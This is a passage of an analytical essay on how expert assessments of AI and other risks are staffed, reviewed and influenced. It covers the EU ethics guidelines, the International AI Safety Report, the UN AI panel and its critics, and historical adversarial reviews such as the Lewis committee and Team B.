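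Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC in the group, gave a similar account. She said that the head of Digitaleurope, a lobby group whose members include Google, Apple and Microsoft, had made sure that "red lines" disappeared. Digitaleurope's head declined to comment. Olle Häggström, who had helped Metzinger with passages that the group left out, wrote that he shared Metzinger's disappointment (Häggström, 2019, *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*).

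The published text confirms that the red lines were removed, but the explanation comes from people who lost the argument. Klöver and Fanta report no reply from the Commission, and the industry members may have had better reasons than their critics suggest. For example, a ban on facial recognition could also have covered uses that many people want. Even so, a group that decides by agreement can hardly adopt anything industry firmly opposes when industry holds half the seats.

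Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, also pushed for a deletion, threatening to leave the group if it kept a section on long-term risks. Metzinger and others had written the section, which covered risks such as systems intelligent enough to become independent of people. The group cut it but kept a footnote, in which it wrote that some members took such risks seriously and many others thought them unrealistic. Readers could at least see what the members disagreed about and which view was more common. The episode suggests that a panel without companies would still bargain over its text.

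In an extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best in the world on the subject. The guidelines were voluntary. Some of the red lines later returned in legislation, when the European Union's AI Act banned some forms of social scoring and restricted live facial recognition by police.

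A sponsor can also ignore its panel. After the Commission published a policy paper on AI in February 2020, Metzinger and fellow panel member Mark Coeckelbergh complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* (Tagesspiegel Background) that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts.

The Commission has since set stricter rules for a different body, the scientific panel that helps enforce the AI Act. Under its regulation (European Commission, 2025), the panel's experts should be independent of every AI provider and publicly declare their interests. Most of the 23 company members of 2018 would presumably not have qualified.

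### The International AI Safety Report

Britain commissioned this report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government originally announced that the report would focus on frontier AI and make no policy recommendations. The rules that followed, in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), formally gave the chair the final decision on the report's scope, writers and wording, although the government had already announced the scope.

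Bengio has won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and warns publicly that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Britain knew his general position when it chose him, which makes this selection in the sense used for expert witnesses, although it would be hard to find an eminent AI researcher without an opinion on the subject.

The British government's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report. For the 2026 edition it shares the job with Mila, a Montreal research institute founded by Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair. The 2024 rules let the secretariat advise the chair on which writers to appoint, and let it coordinate edits after reviewers comment. The institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, listed the 2024 interim report among its own products. The UK government (2025) said it would keep providing the secretariat until participating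 countries agreed on a permanent international home. These arrangements give Britain opportunities to influence the report, but there is no public evidence that officials changed a finding.

#### What the government nominees can do

About 30 countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) nominate people to the advisory panel for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. Many nominees are not independent scientists. The report's July 2025 list includes Sony's chief technology officer, a lawyer from the US Commerce Department and officials from several governments.

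The nominees have little formal power. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that they "provided technical feedback only", while the writers "jointly had full discretion" over the content. Under the 2024 rules, which governed the first report, the chair and secretariat sought consensus among the nominees. If that failed, the chair decided. Nominees who still disagreed with the near-final draft could have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

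That shows dissent better than a general disclaimer does, because readers can see which point somebody disputed. But the rules offered this option only to the nominees. A writer who thought the chair had overstated a risk had no comparable right, even though writers usually know the evidence best.

The 2026 edition names 29 countries with nominees, and the United States is not among them. The list may be incomplete, so the omission does not prove that the American government withdrew, but it leaves in doubt whether the country with most of the leading AI companies took part.

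None of the more than 30 writers works for a frontier AI company. Several come from organisations that concentrate on severe risks, such as Apollo Research and SaferAI. The writers also include Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, a well-known critic of exaggerated claims about AI. Eighteen businesses, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, reviewed a draft, as did about 30 civil society organisations. The writers incorporated comments "where appropriate". Companies could therefore point out errors but could not negotiate the text, as they could in the EU group.

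#### A narrower scope

The first full report, published in January 2025, covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The 2026 edition dropped these topics to concentrate on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It still covers some broader subjects, including jobs and human autonomy.

An obvious objection is that the world's best-known AI safety report does not cover the harm AI already does to people through bias or loss of privacy. Ashwini Vaishnaw, an Indian minister, makes a milder version of this complaint in one of the report's forewords. He writes that for India and poorer countries, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion, and he calls for fair access to computing power and data.

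In his foreword, Bengio defends the change by saying that it followed extensive consultation, that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report complements other work, including the UN panel's. This division of labour is sensible if the UN panel gives enough attention to what the Safety Report left out, but the panel's critics say it has not done so.

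### The UN scientific panel

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus in August 2025. An open call drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 40 people based on expertise, discipline, region and gender, with "due consideration" to governments' nominations. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* excluded UN employees and allowed at most two people from any one country or employer.

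The General Assembly approved the list of members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the United States requested the recorded vote and called the panel an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the panel but was concerned about a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia. Two American academics are members despite their government's vote. The United States would probably have opposed any list, because it objected to the UN having such a panel at all.

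Governments also limited the panel to assessing non-military AI, so it cannot cover autonomous weapons, one of Metzinger's proposed red lines.

#### Who the members work for

Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, counts four members who work mainly for big American technology companies. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists people from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. It also lists a managing director of the Russian bank Sberbank, the founder of Alibaba's cloud business and several founders of smaller AI firms. Employees of large American technology companies hold a tenth of the seats, so industry has far less weight than it had in the EU group.

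Expert panels have reasons to include some people from industry. United Nations University (2025) advised such bodies to draw on private-sector knowledge while avoiding conflicts of interest. That is difficult if the person with the knowledge works for a company under assessment. Such a member could explain how AI developers work and leave the room when the panel discusses that company's models.

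#### Who wrote the report

The members first met in March 2026 and published their preliminary report on 1 July. They met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, said at the launch that the panel wrote the report in about a month and a half.

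Three people from the United Nations University helped with drafting and editing, reporting to the panel on substance and to the university on administration. Nine rapporteurs from other UN bodies also assisted. The UN's technology office coordinates the secretariat, but the UN says it does not direct the scientific work and that the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". According to the preliminary report, the members had full discretion over what to include.

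Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains that this independence was controversial. Developing countries wanted governments to help guide the panel's administration and have more say over nominations. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Almost everyone agreed on limiting the technology companies' involvement.

The governments could not agree on detailed principles for how the panel should work, so the resolution that created it left out the rules of procedure. The panel's co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write them instead. This protects the panel from governments, but it also lets its leaders decide how strictly to police conflicts of interest, including their own.

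### The critics of the preliminary report

Tucker and colleagues published their critique a week after the report appeared. They doubt that the panel has shown it is independent, but say explicitly that their evidence does not show capture. Their four main complaints vary in strength.

#### Money and interests

The report names the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as donors, without giving amounts or conditions. It also omits the members' declarations of interest. According to the UN's FAQ, members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. The FAQ does not specify who examines these disclosures or whether the public can read them.

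Tucker and colleagues note that the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' forms in a searchable database, while the UN's climate panel keeps its forms confidential and has a standing committee review them. Confidential forms are thus not unusual, and the UN's AI panel could answer much of the complaint by explaining who reviews the forms and when a member must withdraw from a discussion.

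In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. Such ties would be a good reason to publish the declarations, but they do not show that anything in the report is wrong. Money from the same donor can also reach both sides of an argument. Tech Policy Press, which published the critique by Tucker and colleagues, has received grants from the Omidyar Network.

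#### Disagreement

The complaint about dissent is stronger. The panel's mandate is to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus, but its disclaimer, which Tucker and colleagues misquote, says only that no member "is expected to endorse every single point". The disclaimer allows for disagreement but doesn't state whether there was any.

According to a United Nations transcript, Ressa said at the launch that forty scientists who have to agree "build toward the center", and that the report is "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". This is plausible, but consensus does not always make a report milder. Suppose one member puts the chance of some harm at 1 per cent, most say 5 per cent and one says 20 per cent. They can all sign both "the chance is at least 1 per cent", which sounds reassuring if printed alone, and "the chance is at most 20 per cent", which sounds alarming if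 printed alone. Whoever drafts the report can therefore make it sound milder or more alarming without any member having to accept something false. Printing the range of estimates would solve this problem.

The co-chairs were more open about disagreement when they spoke. Bengio told journalists that some researchers think AI has reached a plateau, while others expect progress to continue exponentially. Ressa said that forecasts of AI's economic effects differ by a factor of about ten. Both were describing the wider field, so readers still do not know where the forty members disagree.

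#### Evidence from AI developers

The report warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. Tucker and colleagues object that the report's claims about what AI can do rest heavily on evidence from developers or people close to them. For example, according to a personal blog post, flyingpenguin's *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, the panel's claims about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model rely on two Anthropic pages and a post by a participant in Anthropic's security project.

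The panel may have had little alternative to using the developers' evidence. Ressa said that only developers can see how their systems behave in the real world, and that everyone else gets "what they choose to share". Leaving that evidence out would also have misled readers if the model really was dangerous. But the panel could have labelled each claim with its source, so that readers could tell a company's statement about its own product from an outsider's test.

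The critics may go too far in their other example, which concerns estimates of how quickly AI agents are becoming able to complete longer tasks. The best-known estimates come from METR, which takes no money from AI companies but needs their cooperation. "Developer-adjacent" fairly describes that relationship, but METR's measurements are not equivalent to a company's announcement.

#### Priorities

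Tucker and colleagues also say the report prioritizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk and covers existing harms and inequalities in less depth. They think this emphasis matches the research of some prominent panel members, and they ask the panel to explain how it chose its topics.

The contents page only partly supports this. Of the report's eight main findings, one concerns rapidly advancing capabilities and another AI agents. The other six cover the concentration of AI development, unequal inputs and outcomes, unequal influence, the conditions that make AI useful, the erosion of a shared reality, and human rights. The executive summary describes child sexual abuse material and mental health harms before catastrophe. But headings are a crude measure of emphasis, and the report says general-purpose systems are its main topic. The launch also gave catastrophe more prominence. In the press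 release (United Nations, 2026), Bengio warned that science cannot guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the UN panel's definition of AI hides the role of companies. In 2019 the OECD described systems that work towards "human-defined objectives", whereas the UN panel describes systems that "perceive, learn and act" without saying who sets their objectives. Salvaggio attributes this partly to Bengio's concern with AI that behaves in ways its designers did not expect.

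The definition does make it easier to blame "AI" for a company's decisions. But the OECD had already dropped "human-defined" from its definition of AI in November 2023, almost two years before the General Assembly created the UN panel, so Bengio's influence is a doubtful explanation. Salvaggio also acknowledges that the report elsewhere calls design and deployment decisions the primary drivers of harm.

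#### The critics' own position, and the panel's response

Dignum, who co-wrote the critique, is the academic who reportedly threatened to leave the EU group over its section on long-term risk. Her objection to a report she sees as giving such risks too much space is therefore unsurprising. She also sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so she is not opposed to it in principle. *Submission to the United Nations to identify the terms of reference* (Dignum and colleagues, 2025) had set out her and Tucker's ideas on how the panel should operate. None of this makes their complaints wrong, and they disclosed her seat on the advisory body.

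The panel does not appear to have answered the critique point by point. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, which leaves time for some of the changes that Tucker and colleagues propose. They want the panel to publish records of its deliberations and its method, including what counts as consensus. They also want competing views in the text, a committee on conflicts of interest, and pooled funding with a firewall between the scientists and the secretariat. Defining consensus would take almost no effort. Publishing full records might make members who work under authoritarian governments less frank.

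### Line-by-line approval by governments

People often compare the UN panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which works very differently. Governments help choose which questions the IPCC examines, and they comment on its drafts. Scientists write the long underlying reports, and government delegates then have to agree on every line of the summary for policymakers.

The main benefit is that governments find it harder to dismiss a text that their own delegates accepted. Oweke argues that climate and biodiversity assessments have helped bring about collective action when they balanced political legitimacy with scientific credibility. Governments that help set the questions are also more likely to get answers they can use.

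Approval takes a long time, though. An IPCC assessment cycle lasts six or seven years, and Oweke says that approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. An assessment of AI on that schedule, due for publication now, would have begun about two years before the release of ChatGPT. Even rare objections add up when everyone has a veto. If each of 195 governments objected to only one sentence in a thousand, independently of the others, then

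share of sentences with at least one objection = 1 − 0.999¹⁹⁵ = 18%

Real governments negotiate in blocs, so their objections would overlap more than this. But they tend to object to sentences that assign responsibility, so the 18 per cent would not be a random selection. In 2014, for example, governments removed charts of emissions by country income group from an IPCC summary, although the information stayed in the underlying report.

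Bengio gave this sort of "political wrangling" as a reason for the UN's different design, in which scientists on the panel establish the facts and governments discuss what to do about them in a separate forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. When the two mix, he said, "the truth gets distorted". At the launch, both co-chairs refused to recommend any policy, even when a journalist asked whether an international body should check new models before release.

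The case against line-by-line approval is probably stronger for AI than for climate. IAPS's *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* describes AI's effects as harder to measure and predict, and more closely tied to national strategic interests. The United States and China, home to almost all the leading developers, could each delay a sentence about their own companies. The drawback of the UN's approach is that any government can ignore the report without contradicting itself. The American government, for example, had never agreed to any of the text.

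Governments have an intermediate degree of control over the International AI Safety Report, since their nominees can comment on the draft but not block it. They also have some influence over the UN panel. Governments appointed its members, whose terms end in February 2029 according to Minkara, and three governments are donors. A government that disliked the findings could vote against the next list of members or stop donating, which is a weaker and slower form of control than editing the text.

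### Two reports with the same leader

The International AI Safety Report and the UN's preliminary report agree on a good deal. Both describe rapidly improving capabilities, safeguards that may not keep up, and an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may have to act before the evidence is clear. But Bengio leads both, and they have other connections, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be from two independent bodies.

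Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir are members of the UN panel and senior advisers to the Safety Report. Balaraman Ravindran, another panel member, was India's nominee to the Safety Report's advisory panel in July 2025. The UN's nominee was Amandeep Gill, who coordinates the UN panel's secretariat. Mila, which helps run the Safety Report, says several members of its community also contributed to the UN report.

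A second alarming report adds evidence only to the extent that it is independent of the first. Suppose a report has an 80 per cent chance of being alarming if a danger is serious and a 20 per cent chance if it is not. An alarming report then multiplies the odds that the danger is serious by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so a reader who started at even odds should now put the chance at 80 per cent. A second alarming report that was fully independent would multiply the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. If it only repeated the first, the reader should stay at 80 per cent.

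The UN report falls between these extremes. Most of the UN panel's members had no listed role in the Safety Report, and they include a physicist, a philosopher and an expert on children's rights. Bengio also has less power at the UN. The 2024 rules of the Safety Report let him choose the writers and settle the wording. The UN panel's members elected him as one of two co-chairs and had to agree on the text together, so his 39 colleagues could have objected if he had wanted to exaggerate a risk.

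Even if nobody had worked on both reports, they would not be fully independent, because both summarise existing research. If a widely cited study is wrong, both can repeat the mistake. The UN report therefore adds most where it relies on evidence that the Safety Report did not use, or where members from other disciplines examined a claim that AI researchers take for granted.

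## Adversarial review: what happened when opponents checked an assessment

The UN panel's critics had only the published report, but some sponsors have also let critics see the evidence behind an assessment. Adversarial review means examination by people whose job is to find faults, or who are inclined to disagree. We can't yet check forecasts of AI catastrophe against what happened, but we can check two reviews from the 1970s, one on American nuclear reactors and the other on Soviet nuclear forces.

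### The Reactor Safety Study and the Lewis committee

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, recruited Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to estimate the risk of serious reactor accidents. Rasmussen directed the three-year, $3 million project with Saul Levine, a commission staff member. The commission's successor as regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published the result in October 1975. According to the NRC's short official history, *The Reactor Safety Study*, officials had wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely.

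No commercial reactor had ever suffered a core melt, so the team had no accidents to count and instead calculated the risk from the failure rates of parts, using two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a mishap, such as a broken pipe, and follows what happens if each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts with a failed system and works back to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could have caused it.

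Suppose a reactor loses cooling only if two pumps both fail, and each fails once in 100 attempts to start it. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. But if a fire also knocks out both pumps on 1 attempt in 1,000, the total chance is about eleven times as high. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it is easy to underestimate because it may not appear in the records of either pump.

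#### Who reviewed the study

Congressman Morris Udall held hearings on the study in 1976, and later asked the NRC for a new summary because he thought the original was misleading. The NRC refused, but in July 1977 it set up a seven-member review committee under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California. Levine, who had helped direct the study, helped Lewis choose the members. They picked some people who had criticised the study, some who had praised it and some who had taken no position.

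One member worked for the electricity industry's research institute. Another, Robert Budnitz, accepted a job as Levine's deputy before the review was over, and Lewis argued successfully for keeping him. The committee did not look very independent, but its members had a year to work, heard testimony from the industry and its opponents, and could question the study's staff and read internal memos.

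Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the study a conscientious and honest effort and a substantial advance. They considered its method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more, especially to identify which kinds of accident deserved most attention, but they were much less impressed by the study's numbers.

#### A calculation that the reviewers could follow

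Their best example concerned control rods, which stop a reactor's chain reaction. Rasmussen's team wanted the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail. It knew that a single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts, and calculated a lower and an upper bound:

lower bound, if the rods fail independently: (10⁻⁴)³ = 10⁻¹²

upper bound, if 1 per cent of single failures affect all three: 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶

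The team then took the geometric mean of the two bounds, √(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The ordinary average is about 500 times higher, and there was no good reason to prefer either. The reviewers wrote that "the degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind". They preferred a later analysis by NRC staff, who had started from a real case in which a German reactor's shutdown system turned out not to work. The staff's estimate of the chance of failure was four to five times higher than the study's figure for the whole shutdown system.

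The reviewers found some of the study's assumptions too optimistic and others too pessimistic, such as giving little credit to operators who improvise during an accident. They could not tell which errors were larger, so they did not conclude that the study had understated the risk of a core melt. But they were certain that it had understated its uncertainty. The study claimed to be accurate to within a factor of five, although data were scarce for many parts and the team had examined only two reactors in detail before extending the results to a hundred. The reviewers thought the factor should be larger but could not say how much larger.

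#### The summary and the unanswered comments

Few people read the full study, which was nearly a foot thick. A separate executive summary, written for the public, answered questions such as whether a nuclear plant can explode like an atom bomb. Lewis and colleagues criticized its soothing tone and said it described the study poorly. The summary compared deaths from reactor accidents with deaths from cars, aircraft and hurricanes, but its reactor figures counted only people who would die soon after an accident. Many commenters on the draft had asked for the label "early fatalities", since radiation can also cause cancer years later. The study's staff kept "fatalities".

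This was part of a pattern. One company's reviewers had found 45 deficiencies in the draft and counted 34 still in the final version. In reply to another comment, the staff had said radioactive strontium leaking into a small river would stay well below the legal limit. Lewis and colleagues used the study's own figures and found that the level would be ten times the limit.

The committee also published its members' disagreements. In a footnote, Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that core melts were as rare as the study suggested. He also dissociated himself from a section that cleared the study's staff of dishonesty over omitted material on quality control. Readers could see who disagreed and about what, which they cannot do with the UN panel's report on AI.

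#### What the regulator did

The NRC accepted the review's findings in January 1979. In a policy statement that its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), it withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and said that it did not regard the study's estimate of overall accident risk as reliable. Its staff had to send the review to every known recipient of the study and could distribute further copies of the study only with the review attached. They could still use the study's method to compare designs or types of accident.

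About ten weeks later, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The study had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as important sources of risk, and both contributed to the accident. Official inquiries then called for more use of the study's method, and by 1982 the method was an important part of regulation.

The accident also allows a rough check of the study's estimate that the chance of a core melt was about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. If American commercial reactors had run for about 500 reactor-years by then, the chance of at least one melt was about 2.5 per cent, or 12 per cent at the top of the study's fivefold range. One accident is weak evidence, but it counts against the electricity industry's reply to the review, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which argued that the study's figures were most likely quite pessimistic.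 In hindsight, the committee's refusal to say whether the figures were too high or too low looks more justified.

### Team B and Soviet nuclear forces

In 1975 a board of outside advisers to President Ford complained that American intelligence underestimated the Soviet Union's nuclear forces. It proposed that outsiders examine the same secret data to see whether they reached a different conclusion. William Colby, the head of the CIA, put the board off, but his successor, George Bush, agreed the next year. Members of the board helped choose three outside teams. Two studied technical questions, and the third, the one people usually mean by "Team B", studied what Soviet leaders wanted.

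Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, led the third team. Its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (CIA, 1976), states that the members were "deliberately selected" from analysts who took a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did. The team had to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious and threatening than the official estimates suggested, but nobody asked for the best case that they were less so. The team had twelve weeks at most and acknowledged that its report suffered from the haste.

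#### Why the board had reason to worry

The official estimates had been far too low. In 1964 they predicted that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 700 long-range missiles by mid-1970, and it had 1,371. Even the US Air Force, which usually gave higher figures, had predicted no more than 900. These numbers come from the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a later history very critical of Team B. A team of hawks would probably have improved the 1964 estimate.

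By 1976 the situation had changed. The estimates had recognised the Soviet build-up, and a treaty had capped the number of missile launchers. Team B pushed the estimates further in the direction in which they had already moved, and the history compares several of its claims with what happened:

| Subject | Team B's view in 1976 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bombers by 1984 | 500 | 235 |
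| SS-16 mobile long-range missiles | Criticised the official view that the programme would stay small | None deployed |
| SS-20 medium-range missiles | Seriously concerned that they might become long-range missiles | None converted |
| Mobile defences against missiles | The Soviet Union would field them | It did not |
| Military effort | A build-up at a growing pace | Leaders had just cut the rate of spending and did not raise it for nine years |

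All of these errors made the Soviet Union look more dangerous. Team B also thought it ominous that American intelligence had found no sign of a Soviet system for detecting submarines by means other than sound. This reasoning is faulty because if finding signs of such a system would have been evidence of a threat, then looking and finding none must be evidence against one, even if only weak evidence.

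The CIA was the target of Team B's criticism, so a history that it published is not a neutral source. Its claim that virtually all of the team's criticisms proved wrong is overstated. An internal CIA memo from the time, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, supported much of the criticism, especially the complaint that analysts put too little effort into understanding how Soviet leaders thought, but called the charge of consistent underestimation far too simplistic. The CIA's stake in the dispute does not change the number of bombers, however, and Team B's figure was more than twice the real one.

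#### The defence of a one-sided team

In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence considered outside review legitimate but concluded that the choice of members had predetermined Team B's result. Senator Gary Hart went further in the same report, calling the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the official estimate bleaker.

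Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the selection. He argued that the point had been to find out why past estimates were misleading, so it made sense to choose people who had disagreed with them. In 1962 a similar exercise might have used sceptics of the "missile gap", the mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had judged the procedure without judging which side was right. He wrote that an estimate's quality depends above all on its accuracy.

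Wallop was right about that, but accuracy turned out to be a poor defence of Team B. Moynihan's argument also works only if the sponsor already knows whether the current estimate is too high or too low. Past errors are some evidence, but analysts may have corrected them or even overcorrected. A sponsor who doesn't know the direction of the error needs critics on both sides. The CIA's history suggests that the missing critics in 1976 were people who could imagine a weaker Soviet Union, and ten years later the country had a leader who wanted to end the arms race.

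Team B still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that some of the faults Team B found, such as rivalry between agencies and the habit of viewing each weapons programme in isolation, still harm American assessments. That may be true even if Team B's own forecasts were worse than those of the analysts it criticised.

Team B changed the official estimates less than its reputation suggests. It made some CIA statements about Soviet aims more cautious and encouraged military intelligence officers who already agreed with it. The process worked better for the two technical teams. The Senate committee reported real give-and-take with the government's analysts on technical questions but little on Soviet aims. The government had sent fairly junior analysts to debate Pipes's prestigious colleagues, so winning the argument was poor evidence of being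 right.

### The science court

Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist who ran an industrial research laboratory, had already proposed a more formal way to handle such disputes. In the journal *Science* in 1967, he called for an institution that would judge the scientific questions in public controversies and leave the political decisions to elected officials. A presidential task force he chaired published a detailed plan in 1976.

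Each side would have an advocate, called a case manager. The case managers would list the factual claims their cases depended on, and each would accept or challenge the other's. Any claim that both accepted would need no trial. The case managers would argue over the rest in public before a panel of judges, who would be scientists from neighbouring fields, with cross-examination and a referee to enforce the rules. Either side could object to a proposed judge. The judges would then publish what they thought the evidence showed and how uncertain it was, but would not recommend a policy.

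The plan would have prevented some of Team B's faults. Hawks could have made their case, but others would have argued the opposite, and neither side would have written the verdict. Public hearings would not have suited secret intelligence, though, and they would not suit an AI company's confidential data either.

Critics doubted that anyone could separate facts from values so neatly. The judges might agree on how many people a reactor accident would kill, but deciding which accidents to study, or how much evidence is enough, already requires a judgement about what matters. Others feared that the better debater would win, or that scientists would hesitate to question a verdict later because it came from a body called a court. Barry Casper, a physicist in Minnesota, argued that focusing on technical facts would distract from the political choices that people were actually disputing.

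In 1977 the governor of Minnesota proposed a science court for a dispute over a high-voltage power line, which farmers were fighting partly because they feared for their health. The two sides never agreed on the court's terms, and the line went ahead. No federal agency ran the trial that the task force wanted either. Opponents had to accept a procedure before they knew who would win, and a side that expects to win by other means has little reason to do that.

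### The consciousness experiments

Scientists with less at stake have accepted such terms in adversarial collaborations. One of the largest compared two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience, and *Nature* published the results in April 2025.

Integrated information theory locates consciousness mainly in a closely connected network towards the back of the brain. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the front of the brain playing a central part. Leading supporters of both theories helped to design the experiments, and the team registered the predictions publicly before it analysed the results. Researchers committed to neither theory collected the data. They showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each, and recorded brain activity in three ways.

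| Theory | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated information | Areas at the back stay active for as long as the person sees the image | Supported |
| Integrated information | Areas at the back stay synchronised for the same period | Not found |
| Global workspace | The front carries information about what the person sees | Supported for some features but not others |
| Global workspace | The front briefly synchronises with visual areas | Supported |
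| Global workspace | The front shows a burst of activity when the image disappears | Mostly absent |

Neither theory won, and neither side's leading supporters changed their minds. A failed prediction rarely forces anyone to abandon a theory, because the fault may lie in the measurement. For example, synchrony might exist where the researchers had too few electrodes to detect it.

The dispute got worse afterward. The team announced early results in June 2023, and some news coverage suggested that integrated information theory was ahead. That September, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling the theory pseudoscience. Others thought the label was unfair because the theory's predictions had just been put to a public test. The two sides were still arguing in a scientific journal in 2025.

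The experiments produced a list of failures that neither side could easily deny, though the two sides still did not agree. Without the registered predictions, each side could have reported only the rows of the table that suited it. The forecasters' collaboration on AI risk had a harder task, because its main question was about the year 2100 and its participants could not run an experiment.

### A joint statement by two camps on AI

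In April 2025, two widely read publications described very different futures. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, a writer of the International AI Safety Report, wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet and predicts that it will spread gradually.

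People from both camps met at a workshop in July 2025 and spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future. To their surprise, they found none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, then drafted a joint statement, which the others rewrote until they were satisfied. Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

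Much of the agreement depends on the term "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best people can do, but faster and more cheaply. Both camps say that AI will be a fairly normal technology before strong AGI, and that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. The second point is almost true by definition, and it leaves open whether strong AGI is coming.

The two camps agree more substantially on policy. Both want independent auditors to evaluate frontier models during and after training, along with stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They agree that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably behave as people intend, and that AI should not control critical systems. They also think it would be dangerous for a company to speed up AI progress rapidly in secret. A government could act on these points without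 deciding which camp is right about the future.

| Question | *AI 2027* camp | *AI as Normal Technology* camp |
|---|---|---|
| When will strong AGI arrive? | Median guesses of 2030, 2033 and 2035 | Not soon |
| What happens if AI automates AI research? | Probably very rapid progress | Real-world bottlenecks will probably limit progress |
| How much do high benchmark scores show? | Some are important evidence that AI research will soon be automated | Little about how easily AI could do the whole job |
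| Could people control very advanced AI without solving alignment? | They expect other controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman | Other controls will help to manage the effects |

Kapoor and Narayanan also expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The *AI 2027* camp had disputed several of their views in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that "speculative" risks should get low priority. The joint statement does not settle these disputes or give a probability of catastrophe.

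Opponents who agree can also both be wrong. Both camps expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. AI systems have already found important new results in mathematics, so both camps seem to have been too cautious. They knew each other's arguments and relied on much of the same evidence, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

Their similar forecasts for the next few years also make the larger dispute harder to resolve, because an event that both camps consider equally likely wouldn't favour either view if it happened. They said they were working on measures that would distinguish the two futures before either arrives. Their statement is a useful list of shared positions, but it won't be a test like the one the consciousness researchers ran until the two camps publish some of these measures and agree on what each result would mean.

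### When review improved an assessment

These cases are too few and too different to prove what makes review work, but they show that access to the underlying material is not enough. Access was necessary in the reactor case. Lewis and colleagues could expose the control-rod figure because they could follow the arithmetic, and they had much more trouble where the study was too disorganised to follow. But Team B had access to secret intelligence and still made large errors.

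The choice of critics also mattered, though perhaps who was chosen mattered more than who chose them. Levine helped pick the reviewers of his own study, and they still criticised it severely. Having both critics and defenders on the committee, with the right to publish dissents, probably protected the review. Relying on this would be risky, since a different chairman might have been more lenient out of gratitude for the appointment. In the Soviet case, the one-sided choice of critics did the most harm on the question of what foreign leaders wanted, where the evidence left the most room for judgement, as one would expect from Murrie's experiment with forensic experts.

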